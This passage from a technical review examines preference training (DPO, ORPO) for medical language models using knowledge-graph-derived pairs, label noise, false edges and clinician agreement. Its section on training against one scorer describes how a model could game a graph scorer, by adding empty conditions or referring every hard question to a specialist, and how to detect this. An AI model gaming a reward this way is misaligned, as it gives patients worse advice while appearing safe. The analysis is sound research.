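| Spotting a urinary infection in a passage (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries of hospital notes (score from 1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should reply to a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
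| Judging whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The paper gives two different values for Mistral after SFT on the fourth task.)

SFT was enough for the infection task, which follows a strict rule requiring both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO helped on the exam questions, the summaries and the choice of who should reply, but it helped only one of the two models on urgency. DPO also took longer to train, with a thousand steps on the summaries taking 160 minutes, compared with 50 for SFT.

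The exam-question pairs most resemble graph-derived pairs. The chosen answer came from the answer key and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random, much as a program might replace one entity in a triple. Physicians graded the results and rarely disagreed, so the gains of 7 and 8 percentage points over SFT are fairly convincing. The summaries are weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results, while an older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries, so DPO may simply have taught the models to write more like GPT-4.

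Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas contrasting good and bad answers allows "deeper comprehension". Their results are compatible with this explanation, but they didn't test it. A more modest explanation is that DPO makes the models better at choosing between answers they were already likely to give.

Results from medical models that also interpret images are less favourable. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* compares nine versions of DPO with SFT on two such models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. On questions about images, SFT raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, and the DPO versions scored between 39.0% and 42.0%. Two of the versions add a likelihood term to protect the chosen answer, but the term did not help consistently. One of these versions did better with it on LLaVA-Med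 and worse on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Training on new pairs aimed at four errors that the models often made gave better results than any of the nine versions, so the choice of pairs seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula.

### How ORPO differs

ORPO replaces the two stages with one. Its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus λ times a preference term, where the developer sets the weight λ. The preference term is −log σ(log(odds of the chosen answer/odds of the rejected answer)), where an answer with probability *P* has odds *P*/(1 − *P*).

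Suppose the tokens of the chosen answer have an average probability of 0.6 and those of the rejected answer 0.4. The odds are 1.5 and 0.67, their ratio is 2.25, and the preference term is 0.37. If the two probabilities fell to 0.3 and 0.16, the odds ratio and the preference term would not change. DPO's loss can also stay the same when both answers become less likely. But ORPO's SFT term would rise from 0.51 to 1.20 per token, so ORPO, unlike DPO, penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely.

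The drawback of ORPO is that most of its loss may come from imitating the chosen answer. With λ at 0.1, the preference term in this example contributes less than a tenth of the total. A good result may therefore come more from the quality of the chosen answers than from the contrast with the rejected ones.

### MINT and the diagnosis of rare diseases

*Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of SFT, DPO and ORPO in medicine. Its method, MINT, gets preferences from a trained classifier instead of a graph. The classifier uses a patient's photograph, symptoms and basic details to rank 528 rare diseases, while the language model receives only text. The chosen answer lists the ten diseases the classifier ranks most likely, with the true diagnosis moved to first place if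 necessary, and the rejected answer lists the ten it ranks least likely.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 6,522 cases and asked it for ten possible diseases per patient. They also tested it on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes from another source, split by whether the disease was in the training set. The retrieval row is for the model without this training, with entries from two reference databases of diseases and symptoms added to its prompt. Each figure is the share of cases where the ten diseases included the true one.

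| Method | Main test (386 cases) | External notes, diseases in training | External notes, new diseases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5.19% | 5.13% | 20.00% |
| Retrieval | 6.52% | 30.11% | 24.17% |
| SFT | 37.53% | 46.40% | 9.16% |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.49% | 60.99% | 9.48% |
| ORPO | 52.99% | 66.91% | 10.48% |

On the main test, DPO improved on SFT by about one percentage point (roughly four patients), and ORPO improved on SFT by more than 15 points. On the external notes about diseases in the training set, DPO did clearly better than SFT, and the gap between DPO and ORPO was much smaller.

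On the main test, the DPO model learned the classifier's preferences, but this hardly increased the number of correct diagnoses. A separate measure combines how many of the classifier's top ten diseases the model lists with how well it avoids the bottom ten. It rose from 0.17 after SFT to 0.28 after DPO, almost the same as with ORPO (0.29). Diagnoses may have improved so little partly because the ten least likely of 528 diseases are mostly easy wrong answers, which an SFT model would seldom give. Unlike DPO, ORPO also trains the model to reproduce the chosen list, which always has the true disease first.

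In the last column, all three trained models did about half as well as the base model on new diseases. Of the 396 diseases in that group, 377 never appeared in any chosen or rejected list, and training apparently pushed the models towards the diseases that did. Graph-built pairs that cover 200 diseases thoroughly could therefore make a model worse at recognising the rest.

### New facts or better use of old ones

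A medical knowledge graph contains facts that a language model may never have learned, so it matters whether DPO can teach them. The DPO loss gives little reason to expect that it can, because the loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the chosen answer becomes no more likely. A model could therefore stop recommending the wrong antibiotic without learning which one is right.

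The theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly implies that an answer that never appears in the pairs gets no update, because it has no preference signal. In a real network, changes to one answer spill over to others, as happened with "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But there is no reason for the spillover to favour true facts.

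MINT and Liu and colleagues' study of rare skin diseases are both consistent with this account. In MINT, adding DPO raised accuracy on differently worded notes from 46% to 61% for diseases that SFT had already covered, but made almost no difference for diseases outside the training set. In Liu and colleagues' study, nearly all of the improvement came from SFT.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that Savage and colleagues found an improvement on exam questions that weren't in the training set. However, the models may have already known many of the answers. Llama 3's starting score of 7% is surprisingly low, and part of its later improvement may come from giving a specific answer in the expected form.

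None of these studies tested the question directly. A developer could do so by collecting triples that the model gets wrong in all of, say, 50 attempts, then training one copy with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the full pairs. The developer would then ask both copies about the same facts in new words. Until somebody does this, it is safer to assume that DPO mainly changes which known facts the model expresses. Facts that the model lacks are better taught with SFT or placed in the prompt. In MINT's comparison, only retrieval improved on the base model for new diseases.

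### Choosing the settings

β determines how far the model has to move for a given drop in the loss. To reach a margin of 0.6, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 6 when β is 0.1, by only 1.2 when it is 0.5, and by 60 when it is 0.01. Savage and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and chose among them on a separate development set. That is a sensible range for graph-derived pairs. Pipano and colleagues used 0.01, a common setting for DPO, which may help explain why their DPO model deteriorated so badly with repeated passes.

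Labels from a graph are another reason not to train for too long. If seven in ten clinicians prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits their votes best at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a larger margin raises the average loss. A program that applies the graph to the same pair gives the same label every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and there is no natural stopping point. One pass over the data, followed by a test on new questions, is a reasonable default.

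SFT should normally come before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference model because the answers in the pairs usually come from it. When no such SFT model is available, they recommend fine-tuning on the chosen answers first. This applies to most prewritten graph-derived pairs, because the original model might never have produced their sentences. ORPO doesn't need a separate SFT stage. DPO also has to keep two models in memory, although Xiao and colleagues note that classic RLHF needs four.

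MINT's best results came when the chosen and rejected answers each listed ten diseases. Performance fell when the rejected list was longer, perhaps because the extra diseases weakened the useful contrast between the answers. With 50 diseases in the rejected list and 10 in the chosen one, the model could also have learned to recognise the rejected answer by its length.

Developers should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, for both training pairs and held-out pairs. The loss alone doesn't show whether the chosen answers are losing probability, because it can fall as long as the rejected answers lose more. If the chosen answers are losing probability, developers should sample new answers to the same prompts and have a clinician read them. The fall is tolerable if the model now gives the same advice in different words. If the model has started to give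 unsafe advice, such as recommending a lower dose of spironolactone to a patient with a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L, developers should stop training. They should then remove the pairs whose chosen and rejected answers have the highest similarity scores, or add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, and restart from the reference model.

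## How the graph's errors reach the trained model, and how to limit them

A graph-derived label can be wrong because of an isolated error, such as a program linking "ASA" to the wrong entity, or because the graph contains a false edge. Isolated errors are more or less random and mostly weaken what the model learns. A false edge mislabels every pair built from it in the same way, so the model learns the wrong advice.

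### Random errors weaken the preference

The standard model of random label noise, which *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) sets out, gives every label the same chance of being wrong, somewhere below one half. Suppose the better of two answers should win 99% of the time, and 10% of the labels are wrong in this way. The better answer then wins in two situations:

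- The label would have favoured it, and no error occurs: 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.
- The label would have favoured the worse answer, and an error reverses it: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Together these give the better answer a win rate of 89.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a win rate of *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The learned gap therefore shrinks from log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 to log(0.892/0.108) = 2.11. The model still favours the better answer, but the gap is less than half what it should be.

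| How often the better answer should win | How often it wins with 10% wrong labels | Gap with correct labels | Gap with 10% wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 |

Wrong labels shrink the gap most for clear-cut pairs. If 10% of labels are wrong, the gap cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so an answer that one clinician in a thousand would accept gets almost the same gap as an answer that one in a hundred would accept.

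Developers who know the error rate ε can correct the DPO loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as [(1 − ε)*L* − ε*L′*]/(1 − 2ε), where *L* is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled and *L′* is the loss with the labels swapped. When ε is 0.1, this is 1.125*L* − 0.125*L′*.

An example with 100 similar pairs, 10 of them wrongly labelled, shows why it works. *T* is the loss for the true label and *F* is the loss for the false one. The 90 correct pairs contribute 90 × (1.125*T* − 0.125*F*), and the 10 wrong pairs contribute 10 × (1.125*F* − 0.125*T*). The *F* terms cancel and leave 100*T*, the same total as if every label had been right.

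The correction needs almost no extra computing, but clinicians have to check a sample of pairs to estimate ε. In practice, the correction recovers only part of the lost performance. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a general 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 preference pairs after flipping some labels at random. They then used a separate reward model to compare this model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

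| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO corrected with the true error rate | RW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO, the method Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 when the model's learned preference agrees with the label and falls when the two clearly conflict. RW-DPO did well when labels had been flipped, but it also won 52.8% of comparisons when none had been, so part of its advantage must come from something other than handling flipped labels. It caught only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at best half of the labels it flagged were flipped.

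Some flipped labels cannot be identified reliably. Luo and colleagues show that when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows the true preferences perfectly has a 1/(1 + *e*^*m*) chance of misjudging whether it was flipped, where *m* is the true reward gap. That chance is 1% if one answer in the pair is preferred 99% of the time, and 30% if it is preferred 70% of the time.

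### A false edge reverses the advice

PrimeKG's false edge between fondaparinux and heparin-induced thrombocytopenia shows what happens when the errors are not random. A program that trusts the edge could produce this pair:

| Part of the pair | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | My patient has heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. She is stable, her kidneys work normally and we have stopped the heparin. Could I give her fondaparinux? |
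| Chosen answer | No. Fondaparinux is contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. |
| Rejected answer | Yes. Fondaparinux is a reasonable alternative to heparin for her. |

The labels on pairs from this edge are backwards, however many patients the program generates. In the earlier calculation, this edge has an error rate of 100%, so the better answer wins 1% of the time instead of 99%, and the learned gap is −4.60. More data helps to average out random errors, but more pairs from this edge reinforce the mistake. The model might also apply the mistake to other anticoagulants that doctors use for the condition.

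Methods designed for random noise do little about errors of this kind. In a simulation with a simple linear preference model, Luo and colleagues tied the flipped labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The angle was 0.59 radians (about 34 degrees) both for DPO and for the loss corrected with a single error rate. RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.57, compared with 0.15 for a model fitted to correct labels.

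RW-DPO looks for labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. It may miss pairs built from one false edge, because they are consistent with each other and little else in the data may contradict them. Developers could also test the base model on each edge before training and send disagreements to a clinician, which could catch false edges where the model already gives the right answer. This would help least with contraindications, on which the small models that Rayeed and colleagues tested scored barely above chance.

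Average accuracy can hide a type of relation whose labels are all wrong. Suppose a set of 10,000 pairs includes 200 from such a relation, while 95% of the other pairs are correct. Overall accuracy is 93.1%, compared with 95% if the 200 pairs were as good as the rest. A clinician who reads 200 pairs picked at random will see about four from the faulty relation, and the margin of error on the overall accuracy estimate will be at least 3 percentage points, more than the 1.9-point difference. A trained model that gets every question about that relation wrong loses at most 2 percentage points on a test with the same mix of relations.

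A test built from the same graph would not reveal the problem, because the answer key contains the same false edges. Du and colleagues wrote questions that a model could answer only by combining a patient's record with a PrimeKG contraindication. They measured how much the combination improved the model's score beyond the separate effects of the record and the graph. Hospital prescribing supported the edges used in 152 questions and contradicted those used in 580. The extra gain was 0.145 on the first group and 0.150 on the second. They supplied the edges in the prompt rather than training on them, but a model trained on false edges would earn credit on such a test in the same way.

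### Training repeatedly against one scorer

A model trained on-policy against one scorer can learn to give bad advice that the scorer fails to detect, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Besides using drug classes in place of drug names, Abdullah and colleagues list several ways a model could satisfy their graph scorer without giving better advice. It might add a condition that leaves the advice unchanged, such as recommending spironolactone "if her potassium allows" to a woman whose potassium is already 6.2 mmol/L. It might also refer every difficult question to a specialist. The part of the score that rates paths has a separate weakness, because a path through an entity with very many links can look plausible without describing a relevant mechanism.

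If the model were over-optimised, its graph score would keep rising while an independent measure of safety stalled or fell. Abdullah and colleagues report a second measure, which uses fixed rules to check answers for recorded contraindications and breaches of physiological limits. The table gives the share of answers that passed each check.

| Training | Graph scorer | Rule checker | Difference |
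| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 58.4% | 54.6% | 3.8 points |
| Round 1 of ORPO | 78.2% | 74.8% | 3.4 points |
| Round 3 | 86.4% | 82.1% | 4.3 points |
| Round 5 | 90.8% | 86.4% | 4.4 points |

There is little sign of over-optimisation. Both measures were still rising in the last rounds, and the difference between them is about the same as for a model that never trained against the graph scorer. However, the rule checker uses DrugBank, which is also one of the graph's sources, so if DrugBank lacks an interaction, both measures could rate a dangerous answer as safe.

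In one comparison system, selecting answers with a single checker improved them, but by less than that checker's pass rate suggested. The rule checker reviewed the SFT model's answers, and the model tried again, up to three times, whenever an answer failed. The share passing the rule checker rose by 28 points, to 82.4%, while the share passing the graph scorer rose by only 18 points, to 76.1%.

Developers should have clinicians rate some answers from every training round without seeing the graph scores. With 100 answers per round, they could detect a large divergence between the clinicians' ratings and the graph scores. Detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 7% would take roughly 2,200 answers from each round, so small amounts of over-optimisation will probably go unnoticed. If the clinicians' ratings stop improving while the graph score still climbs, developers should stop training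 and go back to the model from the last round in which both improved.

### What Neurosymbolic Alignment still gets wrong

After five rounds, 9.2% of the model's answers still fell below the safety threshold. Abdullah and colleagues classify 5.3% of all answers as minor deviations, such as a slightly imprecise dose, and 3.9% (about 20 of the 500 test scenarios) as moderate or severe violations. They give three main causes, which can overlap:

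- sparse coverage in the graph (4.2%)
- interactions between several body systems (3.1%)
- missing information about timing (2.8%)

These percentages are less certain than they look. The paper's appendix gives the same three figures for its 2,000 training and validation scenarios, but attributes the 3.1% to "optimization drift" and the 2.8% to "linguistic hallucinations". The importance of coverage is better supported, because coverage comes first in both lists.

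Oncology accounts for 67% of the coverage failures. Cancer treatments and the evidence for them can change within months, so a graph built from fixed releases of its sources soon becomes outdated. Abdullah and colleagues also deleted edges and retrained the model. Removing 10% of edges at random lowered the share of answers rated safe from 90.8% to 88.6%, and removing 30% lowered it to 81.4%. Missing edges can do more harm if they concern dangerous combinations. Removing 10% of edges by targeting the most severe interactions lowered the share to 86.1%, about the same as removing 20% at random.

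The scorer has no value for "unknown", so it gives an unrecorded interaction a penalty of 0. Two drugs that nobody has studied together therefore get the same penalty as two drugs tested together and found safe.

Gaps in the graph's interaction records could train the model to favour drugs with short safety records, which could be worse than missing a few warnings. These drugs have had less time to accumulate recorded interactions. Suppose one answer recommends an established combination with a recorded interaction of moderate severity, 0.3, and another recommends a new combination with no recorded interaction. The interaction term multiplies the first answer's score by 0.7 and the second's by 1, so the second is preferred if everything else is equal.

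To update the model after changing the graph, Abdullah and colleagues have to retrain the scorer and repeat all the rounds of ORPO from the start. The full process takes 42.6 GPU-hours, of which 11 are for the graph and scorer (which several models can share) and 31.6 are for each model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $85 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The clinicians' time to check the new edges and test the new model probably costs more.

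They suggest retraining the scorer only on the edges that have changed and starting from the previous model, which might cut the five rounds to two or three, though they have not yet tested these estimates. When an update deletes a false edge, the pairs based on it disappear, but nothing corrects what the previous model learned from them. Developers would need to add reversed pairs, such as one that recommends fondaparinux for the patient above, or restart from a model that never trained on the edge.

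### Treating a gap as unknown

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing information more directly. Its premise is that radiologists leave out findings that are not the reason for the X-ray. In the paper's check, at least one of two radiologists saw cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in 32 X-rays, and the original reports for 14 of them had not mentioned it.

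Their method, PU-DPO, works on pairs that differ in one finding. A language model edits a draft report into one version that mentions the finding and another that omits it. If the original report mentions the finding, the version with it is the better one. If not, ordinary DPO would mark the version without it as chosen. PU-DPO treats the finding as unknown instead, and uses the loss α*A* − α*B* + *C*:

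- α is the share of X-rays that really show the finding.
- *A* is the average loss for preferring the mention, over the X-rays whose reports mention it.
- *B* is the average loss for preferring the omission, over the same X-rays.
- *C* is the average loss for preferring the omission, over all X-rays.

If 50 of 100 X-rays show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but the reports mention it in only 35, ordinary DPO would have 35 pairs in favour of mentioning it and 65 against, 15 of them wrong. In PU-DPO, *C* counts all 100 as pairs against. The term α*B* subtracts the equivalent of 50 of them, and α*A* adds 50 pairs in favour, which restores the correct balance. The method uses the 35 reported cases to represent all 50, so it assumes that they are typical of the 15 that the reports left out.

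Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method by removing mentions at random from reports with known findings and fine-tuning a medical image model on the edited reports. The table gives the trained model's sensitivity, the share of true findings it reported.

| Mentions removed | Effusion: DPO | Effusion: PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly: DPO | Cardiomegaly: PU-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
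| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO held steady while DPO generally got worse, although DPO recovered on effusion at 30%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. For cardiomegaly at 30%, PU-DPO also raised more false alarms than DPO. Its specificity (the share of X-rays without the finding that the model correctly classified as negative) was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for DPO. Dr-DPO, a method designed for general label noise, did no better than DPO on cardiomegaly at 30% and clearly worse on effusion, where its sensitivity was 0.63.

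In these tests, PU-DPO used the true α of 0.5. When Kobayashi and colleagues set α to 0.4 with 20% of mentions removed, sensitivity for effusion fell to 0.69, the same as for DPO. The formula predicts this, because 40% of the reports still mentioned an effusion, and setting α to 0.4 amounts to assuming that there are no others. Setting α too high, at 0.6, raised sensitivity to 0.81 and lowered specificity slightly.

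On real reports, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings than DPO overall, but it did no better for cardiomegaly. In a statistical test on the images, the cardiomegaly cases mentioned in reports differed from the unmentioned ones, so the mentioned cases represented the unmentioned ones poorly.

The basic idea also works well for missing edges, since a program should treat a relation that is absent from the graph as unknown. The formula is harder to transfer because missing edges are concentrated among new drugs and rare diseases, so the recorded edges are unlikely to be typical of the missing ones. Kobayashi and colleagues allow omission rates to differ between types of finding, and developers could similarly group edges by specialty or by a drug's year of approval, but each group would then need its own estimate of α.

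The larger difference is that an X-ray still shows an effusion that the report omits, so a model that has learned what effusions look like can recognise it. If a graph lacks an interaction between two drugs, a question about those drugs usually contains no evidence of it. The method could therefore stop penalising correct answers without teaching the model the missing fact. It also does not address false edges, because it assumes that every edge in the graph is true.

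### Remedies and their costs

Clinician review is still the most reliable protection against false edges. The measures below reduce the number of edges clinicians have to check, or catch some of the errors they miss.

The easiest way to limit these errors is to discard uncertain pairs. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 pairs rely on an edge being absent from the graph, and 13% of them have the wrong label, compared with 3% of the other 7,000. Dropping the 3,000 removes 390 of the 600 wrong labels and halves the error rate from 6% to 3%. It also removes 30% of the data, and most of the lost pairs will concern the subjects that the graph covers worst, such as new drugs. The model then gets little training on those subjects, and testing it on a set filtered in the same way will not reveal the gap.

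Requiring two sources for each fact works better against false edges. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, 50 of them false, and a second source contains 60% of the true edges but only 2% of the false ones. Keeping only the edges found in both leaves 570 true edges and 1 false one, and discards 380 true ones. But if the second source was copied from the first, it might also contain 60% of the false edges, and the error rate would stay at 5%. Medical databases reuse much of each other's content, so developers need to trace where the fact in each database came from.

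Sources can also contradict each other. *Developing a Knowledge Graph Framework for Pharmacokinetic Natural Product-Drug Interactions* (2022) describes a graph, built partly from published papers, that can contain one edge for a substance inhibiting a target and another for the opposite effect. Some of these contradictions arise because the evidence changed over time, and the paper concludes that people have to check them by hand.

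Weighting by relation type uses the results of the audit. A simple choice is to multiply the loss of each pair by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate of its relation. A relation that is 97% accurate gets a weight of 0.94, one that is 75% accurate gets 0.5, and one that is 50% accurate gets 0. PrimeKG has more than three contraindications for every indication, so without weights the less reliable contraindications would dominate a set drawn evenly from its edges. This weighting requires a separate clinical audit of each relation. It would also reduce the influence of contraindications, although they concern the most dangerous mistakes, and would give a false edge the same weight as a true one of the same type.

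Developers could also put a separate error rate for each relation into the corrected loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a wrong label differ from pair to pair. For graph-derived pairs, the source and age of the edge might help to predict that chance. Per-pair rates are more realistic than a single rate, but as Luo and colleagues point out, the correction gives the right answer only if the model of the errors is correct.

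The remaining option is to check answers when people use the model. Abdullah and colleagues propose a small, fast program that predicts each answer's graph score and sends low-scoring answers to a full check against the graph or a set of rules. They expect about 9% of answers to need the full check, but they have not built the system. They also tested a comparison system that rewrites an answer after feedback on which rule the answer broke, and its results suggest that such checks are worthwhile. Without preference training, 83.7% of its answers passed the rule checker, only 2.7 points fewer than for the fully trained model, although the rule checker had also guided the rewriting.

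This kind of check can use a corrected graph the same day, without retraining the model, but answers take longer and somebody has to maintain the graph for as long as the model is in use. The proposed first stage predicts the graph scorer's rating, so an answer with a drug interaction missing from the graph would get a high rating and never reach the full check. Answers that recommend two or more drugs should therefore always go to the full check, which should use a different source from the graph that produced the training pairs.

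## What clinicians' preferences measure, and how far clinicians agree

A graph-derived pair can be factually correct and still differ from a clinician's choice, because clinicians weigh more than facts. Clinicians also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any substitute can match them.

### What clinicians weigh

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, comes with written criteria for scoring the answers. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the five headings for these criteria: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The table below divides medical judgement slightly more finely and compares each part with what a knowledge graph can hold.

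| What clinicians weigh | What a graph can represent | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Whether a recorded fact supports or contradicts a claim | Claims about facts missing from the graph |
| Harm | Recorded contraindications and drug interactions | How likely the harm is for this patient |
| Completeness | Which recorded facts an answer mentions | Which of those facts this patient needs |
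| Urgency | Links between symptoms and dangerous diseases | How fast the symptoms are changing and how soon to act |
| Fit to the patient | Conflicts with the patient's other diseases and drugs | Dose, the patient's wishes and what care is available locally |
| Clarity | Nothing | Order, length and plain wording |
| Tone | Nothing | Warmth and respect |

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, asked clinicians for the reasons behind their choices. Clinicians type their own question into the MedArena website, read answers from two unnamed models and choose one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices and explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references. The reasons varied by task. Clarity accounted for 60% of those given for patient communication, and depth and detail for 75% of those given for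 clinical paperwork.

This suggests that many real choices are between two factually acceptable answers, where a graph can contribute little. It doesn't mean that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy, because they explained fewer than one choice in ten and have no reason to mention accuracy when both answers are accurate.

### How often clinicians agree

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply to people seeking mental health support, using a variant of DPO that balances several aims, including empathy and safety. Six licensed clinicians then compared its replies with the original model's on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which. They picked the better reply, or declared a tie, on each of seven criteria.

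With ties excluded, one clinician matched the majority of the other clinicians 65.5% of the time on overall preference and 80.0% on safety. With ties included, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety.

Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is fairly high, because it discounts the agreement expected by chance when both raters tend to favour the same option. If two clinicians each picked the trained model on a random 70% of questions, they would agree on about 58% of them and have a kappa of about zero.

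The same problem affects any automatic judge. Beikzadeh and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the replies while role-playing 50 patients. It matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, more often than a single clinician did. But it picked the trained model on every one of those questions, so a rule that always picked the trained model would have scored the same without reading the replies. A substitute for clinicians therefore has to beat such a rule as well as the 65.5%.

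Figures from other fields suggest that agreement depends on what clinicians are judging:

- *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* had nine physicians compare computer-written summaries of hospital stays.
- Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had three physicians choose between two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions.
- *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians mark answers as correct or incorrect.

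| Judgement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which psychotherapy reply is better overall | 65.5% | 0.05 |
| Which psychotherapy reply is safer | 80.0% | 0.18 |
| Which discharge note is better | 62% to 74% | 0.33 |
| Which answer to a medical question is better | about 70% | 0.47 |
| Whether an answer to a clinical question is correct | 84.1% | 0.61 |

Only the large differences in this table mean much, because the psychotherapy rows compare one clinician with a majority, the other rows compare pairs of clinicians, and the corrected figures come from several related statistics. The 70% is calculated from Lyu and colleagues' report that all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of questions and split two to one on the rest. With only two options, 70% agreement would normally give a kappa of at most 0.40, so the reported 0.47 suggests that physicians could also choose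 a tie.

Physicians seem to agree more about whether an answer is correct than about which of two answers is better. In a separate test on diagnostic cases, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found 77% agreement between physicians who scored answers against a list of criteria.

These agreement rates limit how often any substitute can match an individual clinician. Suppose two clinicians agree on 70% of pairs, and a perfect substitute always picks the answer that most clinicians prefer. If every pair is equally contested, about 82% of clinicians favour the more popular answer in each pair, so the substitute matches an individual clinician about 82% of the time. If clinicians are instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it matches only 70% of the time. A graph that matched individual clinicians on 75% of pairs could therefore be close to the best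 possible. For judgements of correctness, where agreement is 84%, the same calculation gives a maximum of between 84% and 91%.

### Why clinicians disagree

Little of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench came from some being stricter than others, so replacing the strictest physicians would do little to reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether an answer met one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance.

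Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If a question about metformin doesn't mention the patient's kidney function, each physician has to make an assumption about it. Developers can prevent some disagreement by putting such details in the prompt, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians disagreed most on whether an answer sought enough context (30.0% of cases) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). A graph of facts represents both poorly, so it would be hard to test on them even if developers extended it.

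Psychiatrists can also disagree because they have different ideas of good care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and was only 0.204 even for correctness. Ratings diverged most on answers about hallucinations and suicide.

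Interviews helped explain this. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, and another asked whether the answer would encourage the person to seek help. The third stressed cultural context and wanted an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI, not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 for how well they stated their limits.

These correlations probably overstate the problem for preference pairs. A psychiatrist who marks every answer down by two points still prefers the same answer in each pair. Correlations also tend to be low when most answers are similar in quality. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a structured safety form reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Their ratings ranged widely, with 31% at best practice and 24% at high potential for harm, which makes agreement easier.

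Differences in priorities would still affect how pairs are labelled. If one answer is safe but cold and the other is warmer but slightly riskier, the majority label depends on the priorities of the psychiatrists the developers happened to recruit.

### Preferred answers and safe answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of preference with safety. It covers 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models, along with more than 376,000 ratings. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries contributed through an online platform called MOOVE. The ratings run from −2 to +2, and the researchers count −1 or below as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or harm someone.

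Their main argument is that the models clinicians prefer are not reliably the safest. These are five of the twelve models for which they give results:

| Model | Preference rank | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
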